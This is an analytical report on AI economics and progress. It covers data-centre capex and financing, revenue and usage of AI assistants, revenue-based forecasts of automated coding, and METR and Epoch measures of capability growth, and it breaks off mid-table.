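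How much computing power companies buy in 2027 depends on prices. If capex grows by 60% and computation per dollar improves at its recent rate of 1.49 times a year, they will buy about 2.4 times as much as the year before. If higher memory prices cancel that improvement, they will buy only 1.6 times as much.

### Commitments for later years

Companies have also promised to spend much more than they have spent so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

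These figures cover very different lengths of time, so they are a poor guide to spending in any one year. Meta has committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not started yet, some of which run for 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion evenly over 30 years, it would pay about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of its planned capex for 2026. The figures also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and leave out existing debts and leases that have already begun.

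Anthropic, which rents most of its computing capacity, disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November 2026 securities filing. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, meeting the commitments would take more than 22 years. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would take about three. Anthropic is therefore counting on very fast growth, though a long contract may also give it more time to spend the money.

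Adding Anthropic's figure to the $3 trillion would count many of the same data centres twice. When an AI developer promises to rent servers, the cloud company records a future sale and then signs its own contracts for chips, buildings and power. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are waiting to fulfil, so about half of these orders depend on two young companies being able to pay.

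### Where the money comes from

Until recently the largest companies paid for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. Free cash flow is the operating cash a company has left after capex. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports that the company's operations brought in $39.1 billion that quarter, while it spent $44.9 billion on capex. Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. In the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, while Microsoft's was still positive.

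After its first negative quarter, Alphabet still had $242.5 billion in cash and securities, and its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was positive, so negative cash flow doesn't mean that the companies are close to running out of money. But the build-out now depends more on outside investors. The credit-rating firm S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow at all five companies and Oracle to be negative in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

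Bonds cover much of the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Companies also sell shares. In July, Alphabet was preparing a $40 billion share offering and had gone two quarters without buying back its own shares, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026).

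Leasing lets a company use a data centre without paying for it upfront. Often a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows to build the data centre, and the cloud company signs a long lease or guarantees part of the building's future value. Lenders rely on that commitment, but much of it stays off the cloud company's balance sheet. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found about $3 trillion of such commitments at seven large companies, compared with $770 billion of debts and leases on their balance sheets.

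Suppliers also fund their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, plus a gain on its investment if the developer's valuation rises, before anyone outside the two companies has paid for anything. Alphabet both owns part of Anthropic and rents servers to it. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion, but 69% of this came from increases in the estimated value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

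Such deals can make commercial sense, because a supplier may understand a customer's prospects better than a bank does. But they make sales figures less reliable as evidence of demand, and they spread losses if the customer fails. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warns that the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so stress in one area is more likely to spread to others. It estimates that hyperscalers have more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, and says these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

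Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, are already under some strain. In early November, insurance against a default by CoreWeave, one of the largest, cost a record 12.7% of the insured debt per year, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

### What the investors must believe

The best reason to treat investment as evidence of a takeoff is that some investors know things outsiders don't. Alphabet develops frontier models, tests them before release and sees what customers do with them. By July 2026 it had raised its spending plan for the year three times, and its shares fell 7% after the third increase. Managers who accept such a fall probably expect the investment to be profitable.

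The companies making these investments need not believe in a takeoff. A rough estimate of the revenue needed to justify the spending assumes that the assets last five years, investors want a 10% annual return, and running costs take half of revenue. The $740 billion of capex in 2026 would then have to bring in about $390 billion a year. If companies spend the same amount every year, they will have five years' worth of assets in use at any time and will need about $2 trillion a year. At $1.5 trillion of annual capex, they would need about $4 trillion a year.

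World output is over $100 trillion a year, so even $4 trillion is less than 4% of it. AI could earn that much by doing a modest share of the world's office work, even if it never outperformed people at most of it. Ordinary demand is also growing quickly. Alphabet's cloud business grew by 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present to the early years of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, when the company also invested for years before demand caught up.

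S&P similarly assumes in most of its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028. This is a normal investment cycle, and the forecasts do not depend on an intelligence explosion.

Rivalry can justify the spending even for a company that doubts AI will be so profitable. If the managers of a $3 trillion company see a 10% chance that a competitor's AI will destroy half the company's value, avoiding that loss is worth up to $150 billion to them. This amount depends on both the probability and the size of the loss, so a very large company may spend heavily to guard against a loss it considers unlikely.

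Herding weakens the evidence further. Managers are more easily forgiven for overspending along with everyone else than for being alone in missing a major technology, so they have a reason to match their rivals' spending. And if each company takes the others' budgets as a sign that those companies know something, five large budgets may provide little more information than one.

Borrowing also weakens the argument that companies are risking their own money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion in five years, with about half of it financed from outside the companies, mostly through debt. Lenders risk their own money, but they only need the borrower to survive and repay, which doesn't require a takeoff. A rich company can repay them from advertising or retail revenue even if its AI business fails.

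The spending is good evidence that well-informed companies expect AI to be a large business, but much weaker evidence that they expect it to far exceed human abilities within a few years. Spending too large for ordinary revenue to repay would be better evidence of the second expectation. If spending reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, investors would need AI to replace a large part of all human work to recover their money. Current budgets are far below that level.

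### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Earlier booms show that investors can be right about a technology and still build too much of it. In the mid-1840s the British Parliament authorised thousands of miles of new railway. Companies left about a third of it unbuilt, and by 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value. The railways they did build became much of the national network, and trains changed the economy over the following decades.

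In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, which is extremely fast, but many believed it was doubling every hundred days. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy more equipment, and lost heavily when those customers failed. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, and later companies used much of the cable.

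The AI boom resembles the dot-com-era fibre boom in its circular financing and its reliance on very fast growth. In December 2025 the Bank of England also found US share valuations close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. But AI computing capacity is scarce, whereas most of the fibre was unused. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

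AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas cable in the ground works for decades. This makes overbuilding more costly, because if demand arrives five years late, most of today's chips will be of little use by then.

In both booms, the spending peaked within a few years while the economic effects took decades, though these precedents don't show that AI investment is a bubble.

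### What interest rates and share prices show

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper, uses interest rates to infer that investors consider transformative AI by 2043 unlikely. If investors expected AI to multiply world output, rates should already be high, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand higher rates to part with their money.

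The standard formula for the first case is r = ρ + θg. Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer having money now rather than later, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If consumption grows by 30% a year, the interest rate is 31%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a more detailed model, in which interest rates settle at about 35% once transformative AI has raised growth to 30%.

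The test works well only when investors are confident in their predictions. With the same values for ρ and θ, a 30-year bond should now yield about 22% a year if investors are certain that growth will jump to 30% in ten years. The yield should be 5.3% if they think the jump has a 50% chance, and 3.35% if they think it has a 10% chance, which is only 0.35 percentage points above the 3% the bond would yield without any AI. The effect is small because investors buy bonds mainly for the scenarios in which they will still need the money. Low interest rates can therefore rule out a widespread belief that a takeoff is almost certain, but not a belief that it is a serious possibility.

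Interest rates have risen since 2023. By November 2026, government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The Bank of England attributes much of the rise to energy prices, the conflict in the Middle East and worries about government debt. It says AI investment may also be raising interest rates after inflation by increasing the demand for capital. Borrowing to build data centres would raise rates even if the investments later failed, so high rates now are poor evidence that investors expect a takeoff. The argument that low rates show investors don't expect one is also much weaker now that rates have risen.

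A more precise method is to measure how bond yields change when a developer releases a new model. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US yields fell around the releases of a set of mostly closed models, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about growth raises yields. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that yields rose around their releases. The pattern was similar for government, corporate and inflation-protected bonds. He concludes that the total effect of AI releases on yields may be smaller than the earlier result suggested.

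These studies measure surprises rather than expectations. Yields could fall after the release of a good model if investors had expected a better one, even if everyone still expected a takeoff. Few major models have come out, and other economic news arrives at the same time. The difference between open and closed models might also reflect who investors think will profit. It is therefore hard to turn either result into a probability of rapid growth.

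Share prices are also hard to interpret. According to the 2023 paper, the owners of advanced AI and the companies that supply what it needs should become more valuable, while companies that AI can replace should become less valuable. But chipmakers and cloud companies could also gain from an ordinary software boom, and a takeoff might hurt their shareholders if competition pushed down the price of AI or governments took control of it.

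Defenders of the test say that anyone who is sure of a takeoff should be able to get rich by betting on it, and that such bets would move prices. This is a reasonable challenge to people who claim to be certain, but winning a bet on catastrophe is useless to someone who does not survive it, and a bet on extreme abundance pays off when money matters least. Few investors will tie up their savings for ten years for either reward, so prices could stay wrong for a long time. Market prices are still useful as evidence of what investors believe now, and many investors do not seem to treat a takeoff as near and almost certain.

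### What a crash would show

AI shares fell sharply several times in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, after the Democratic Party won control of the US Congress, Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion in value. Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD fell 17%. The Straits Times attributes the fall to fears that politicians and local opposition would delay data centres, and that smaller companies would struggle to raise money at higher interest rates. Investors were already worried about returns on AI spending, but none of the reported triggers concerned what AI models can do.

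A larger crash would mainly show that investors had lowered their expectations of profit, or wanted more compensation for risk. Profits can collapse while capabilities improve. For example, if a cheap open model matched the best closed ones, customers would gain and the companies that spent most on data centres could lose a lot of money.

A crash could still slow AI down, because developers would find it harder to raise money and builders would cancel projects. In November, UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the capacity US data centres were due to add in 2028. Existing chips would keep running, though, and might become cheaper if bankrupt owners had to sell them. The effect on training would therefore be delayed, and would be smaller for a developer with plenty of cash or a rich parent company.

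The reason for a crash would matter more than its size. If customers cancelled contracts because AI agents kept failing at their work, or if developers disclosed that much larger training runs had produced hardly any improvement, either would be direct evidence for a plateau, and equally strong evidence whether or not share prices moved.

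## How widely are AI assistants used, and is revenue following?

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in the year to August 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about half. OpenAI now earns roughly twice as much per user, partly because customers now pay for agents that do whole tasks.

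### From chat to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered one message at a time, and the user had to check the answer, copy it to where it was needed and decide what to ask next. An agent does much of this itself. A coding agent fixing a bug edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it stops. Agents greatly increase how much AI a customer can use, because a person can read only so many answers in a day, but one programmer can leave several agents running overnight.

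*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised this to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion.

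### How many people use assistants, and how often?

문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Growth then slowed, and OpenAI, which had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, took until July 2026. 문 attributes the slowdown to competition from Google and Anthropic, so some of the users OpenAI expected may have chosen another assistant.

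ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The gain of 200 million in two months is surprising after a gain of 100 million in the previous five. OpenAI may have counted users differently in July, when its announcement referred to "active users".

The best public evidence on how much people use ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week. That averages fewer than four messages per user per day, though a weekly user may send only one a week. About 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work. The study covered only consumer accounts, not employer subscriptions.

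Surveys also show that far more workers use AI occasionally than daily. At the end of 2025, Gallup found that about half of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 12% used it every day. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

People also use assistants more as they get used to them. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). Averages like these can also rise because light users quit.

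### Firms with licences and firms that work differently

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 17%. The new wording raised the share by about as much as the previous two years of growth had. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Among large firms, the share was 55%.

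These surveys count a firm where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole customer service around agents. Developers' customer counts have the same weakness. OpenAI had 9 million paying business users in February 2026 and over 2 million business customers in July. Even if the number of users had doubled by July, the average would be only about nine per business.

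A company can buy a licence for every employee without changing how they work. But it usually pays for agents according to how much they do, so spending on agents is better evidence that work has changed. This spending can still be misleading, because a firm may spend heavily on a trial and then abandon it.

### How fast is revenue growing?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its November securities filing. This was 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, and is equivalent to $68 billion a year. But growth from the previous quarter fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

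If sustained for a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 35 (2.44⁴), and growth of 47% a quarter would multiply it by about 4.7 (1.47⁴). The percentages also imply that revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars too.

A single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the second quarter was exceptional. The two quarters together multiplied revenue by about 3.6, equivalent to 13-fold growth a year, which is close to the growth over the whole year. Even if growth stays at 4.7 times a year, it will be extraordinary for a company of this size. You and Bye note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

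OpenAI's latest revenue figure is over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion in August 2025. This is not fully comparable with Anthropic's figure because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80.

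The two companies' combined annualised revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion in August, a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year. Growth may have slowed during 2026, as revenue almost doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

### Can the hardware serve this many agents?

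Running agents requires different things from a chip than training does. To produce each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters and stored data about everything earlier in the session from memory, then does relatively little arithmetic. Sessions become very long when an agent reads dozens of files. An agent's speed depends heavily on how much memory the chips have, how fast they can read it and how quickly they can exchange data. Long sessions can also fill the fastest memory, so operators have to move some data to slower storage, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains.

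Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes account of this by comparing chips on memory and on communication between chips, as well as on operations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with data on chip sales and finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. The same amount of raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. These figures measure what the chips could do, not how much people use agents, and developers also need many of the same chips for training and experiments.

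*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on today's most capable models. The estimate is based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Because agents can work around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. It is still unclear whether there will be enough work that they can do well at a price customers will pay.

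AI companies are currently short of computing power rather than customers, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). This shortage may already show in Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue grew 12-fold in a year while its compute spending grew only about fourfold, so its revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold, as did its revenue.

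Anthropic now earns about $1.70 for every dollar it spends on compute. It could raise this ratio by charging more, running its models more efficiently, or using more of its chips for customers and fewer for research, but none of these can continue indefinitely. Once the ratio stops rising, revenue can grow only as fast as compute spending, which grows about fourfold a year. Revenue growth in the third quarter, at a rate of 4.7-fold a year, was already close to that.

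### Using revenue to forecast automated coding

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue as one way to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff.

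They begin with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. So far the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and index score, and R is the revenue expected when the score reaches E. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown, so it assumes that revenue is now growing fivefold to sevenfold a year.

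Linking revenue to capabilities instead of dates lets the revenue forecast change along with the capabilities forecast if companies build data centres more slowly or AI starts to speed up AI research.

The last step is to choose how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Nobody has built one, so the authors have to guess. A simpler calculation shows how much the guess matters. It assumes steady growth from Anthropic's $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and two thresholds chosen only for illustration:

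| Revenue growth per year | Reaches $1 trillion a year | Reaches $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 6× | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 4.7× | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 3× | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |

Raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by one to two years. Slowing growth from tenfold to threefold a year delays it by one to two and a half years. A poor guess about the threshold therefore does not move the date much, as long as growth stays fast.

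Two other forecasts are based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the length of the coding tasks it can complete. All three methods gave similar dates. After combining them and adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo has a median forecast of November 2027 for an Automated Coder, Halstead has January 2029 and Lifland has January 2030. These dates assume that only technical limits slow development.

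The agreement between the three methods is less reassuring than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. They also give more weight to the speed-up of programmers than to revenue.

### Prices, coding and sales won from rivals

Revenue depends on prices as well as on how useful AI is. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to Epoch AI. If customers only wanted last year's abilities, a developer would need to sell about 13 times as much to keep its revenue steady. Most of the growth therefore has to come from new uses and better models.

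*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the method. Using more than 21,000 listed prices, Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. A customer's bill can therefore rise because agents use more tokens, even if they complete no more tasks.

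A shortage of chips could also raise revenue by making access to the best models more expensive. But if several developers have nearly equal models, a price war could hold revenue down however capable the models become, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected. Another reader suspected that company trials and money from suppliers had inflated AI revenue.

Zhu also found that removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The scores therefore ranked models reliably without reliably measuring the distances between them. Zhu did not use the ECI, but a rule that links revenue to every 15 ECI points depends on such distances.

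Much of the revenue comes from programming. In September 2025 Anthropic published a study that sampled conversations with its app and requests that software sent directly to its models. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, accounted for 36% of use in the app and 44% of the direct requests. This makes revenue more relevant to a forecast about coding, but riskier to extrapolate. If the world has about 30 million professional programmers who earn an average of $50,000 a year, their total pay is $1.5 trillion. Cheaper software would increase demand, but coding alone is unlikely to bring an AI developer anything like $10 trillion a year.

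Anthropic has also grown by winning customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI. The table compares annualised revenue in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, using August figures for OpenAI.

| Revenue of | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.6 billion | $68 billion | 12× |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $40 billion | 3× |
| Both together | $19 billion | $108 billion | 6× |
| Larger of the two | $13 billion | $68 billion | 5× |

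The forecast is about the leading developer, which was OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. The leader's revenue grew about fivefold, at the low end of the AI Futures Project's assumption of five to seven times. Extrapolating from Anthropic's own growth would have been a mistake, because a company can't keep taking customers from a rival once it has most of them.

The next year will provide a better test. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, 13 points above the August figure. If the scores are comparable, the formula implies that the leading developer's revenue should rise about sevenfold, to around $500 billion a year, or about fivefold with the paper's more cautious growth rates. Customers need time to adopt a new model, and chip supply limits how quickly any developer can serve them, so slow growth over a few months would not refute the formula. But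 if revenue only doubled by late 2027, the link between ECI scores and revenue would look much weaker.

### What does wide use predict?

Wide use brings in money that pays for more computers. It also shows developers where their products fail, although many business contracts forbid them to train on customers' data. The money and feedback may not speed up progress if useful research ideas become harder to find.

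Assistants could also keep spreading even if models stopped improving. Most firms have yet to try agents on tasks that today's agents can already do, and a company that uses agents in one department can extend them to others. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion a year in 2027 and capabilities then froze, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Another year of threefold revenue growth would therefore not rule out a plateau in capabilities.

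If frontier AI revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal the current output of the whole world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to argue that growth must slow within those six years unless AI transforms the economy. They do not present it as a forecast. They expect revenue growth from an ordinary technology to slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and eventually to 20–30%.

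How long revenue can keep rising depends partly on whether growth comes from better models or from more people using existing ones. If each new model makes existing customers spend more, revenue can rise as long as models improve, whereas growth that comes mainly from new customers should slow once most potential customers have signed up. ChatGPT's user growth has slowed recently while revenue per user has risen, which fits better with growth from improved models. But this could also happen if the use of existing abilities were still spreading inside firms.

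Revenue and user numbers would be least informative during a software intelligence explosion, because developers can use new models in their own research before they sell them. Anthropic, for example, began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. When chips are scarce, a developer that expects large gains from automated research may use its chips to run its own agents rather than serve customers, so its revenue could stall while its research sped up.

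## Are models improving faster than before?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than in the years before, according to both main public measures. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and more recently about every 3.6 months.

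It is harder to tell whether the pace of improvement rose once or is still rising. A new training method could cause a single rise, but if AI were speeding up AI research more and more, the pace should keep rising.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Raw benchmark scores are hard to compare over several years, because the tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy for today's models, and the old models would have failed almost everything on today's tests. Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the scores together:

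expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability.

Suppose a is 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, they score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The easy benchmark separates the weaker models well and the hard one separates the stronger models, so together they place all four on one scale. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as enough models have benchmarks in common.

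The scale has no natural unit, so by convention Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. At 14 points a year, the frontier covers that 20-point gap in about 17 months, whereas it would take 40 months at 6 points a year.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a faster rise on a scale like the ECI isn't enough to show that models are improving faster. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 120 to 130. Stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration, and compressing it would make the same progress look like a slowdown. Lewis is right that no scale settles how much better a model "really" is, but the objection is weaker when measures built from different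 tests change pace at about the same time.

ECI scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by late October Epoch AI listed it at 166. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. The single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

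### Which curve fits the data?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

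A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

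A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not targeted this kind of work with reinforcement learning. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to detect a change in the trend.

The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may be weaker in other areas. Epoch also cannot say exactly what caused the acceleration, because in the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to reason at length, and gave them more compute to answer with.

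### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began measuring the length of tasks because agents seemed to fail mainly at stringing many steps together, and less often for lack of skill at a single step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea. In the current method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.

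AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results of each agent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

In the paper behind the announcement, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon for 80% success is about one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. If the same curve held at the extremes, its horizon for 99% success would be about 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure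 them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. Such an agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

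METR also compares models with professionals who are seeing each task for the first time, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who already knew the project could be much faster. A long task must be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

### The time-horizon trend

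METR has published several estimates of how fast horizons grow. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes about 3.3 times as long in a year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3).

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7× |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17× |
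| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10× |

The November figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't by themselves show continuing acceleration. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the enlarged one. The change of tasks explains about half of the drop from the long-run figure of 196 days to 131. The November rate is also slower than the rate since 2024 that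 METR published in January.

The pace is easier to see by comparing individual models. METR estimated the first four horizons below using the January tasks. The last is based on a 40-hour working week.

| Model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 27 months |
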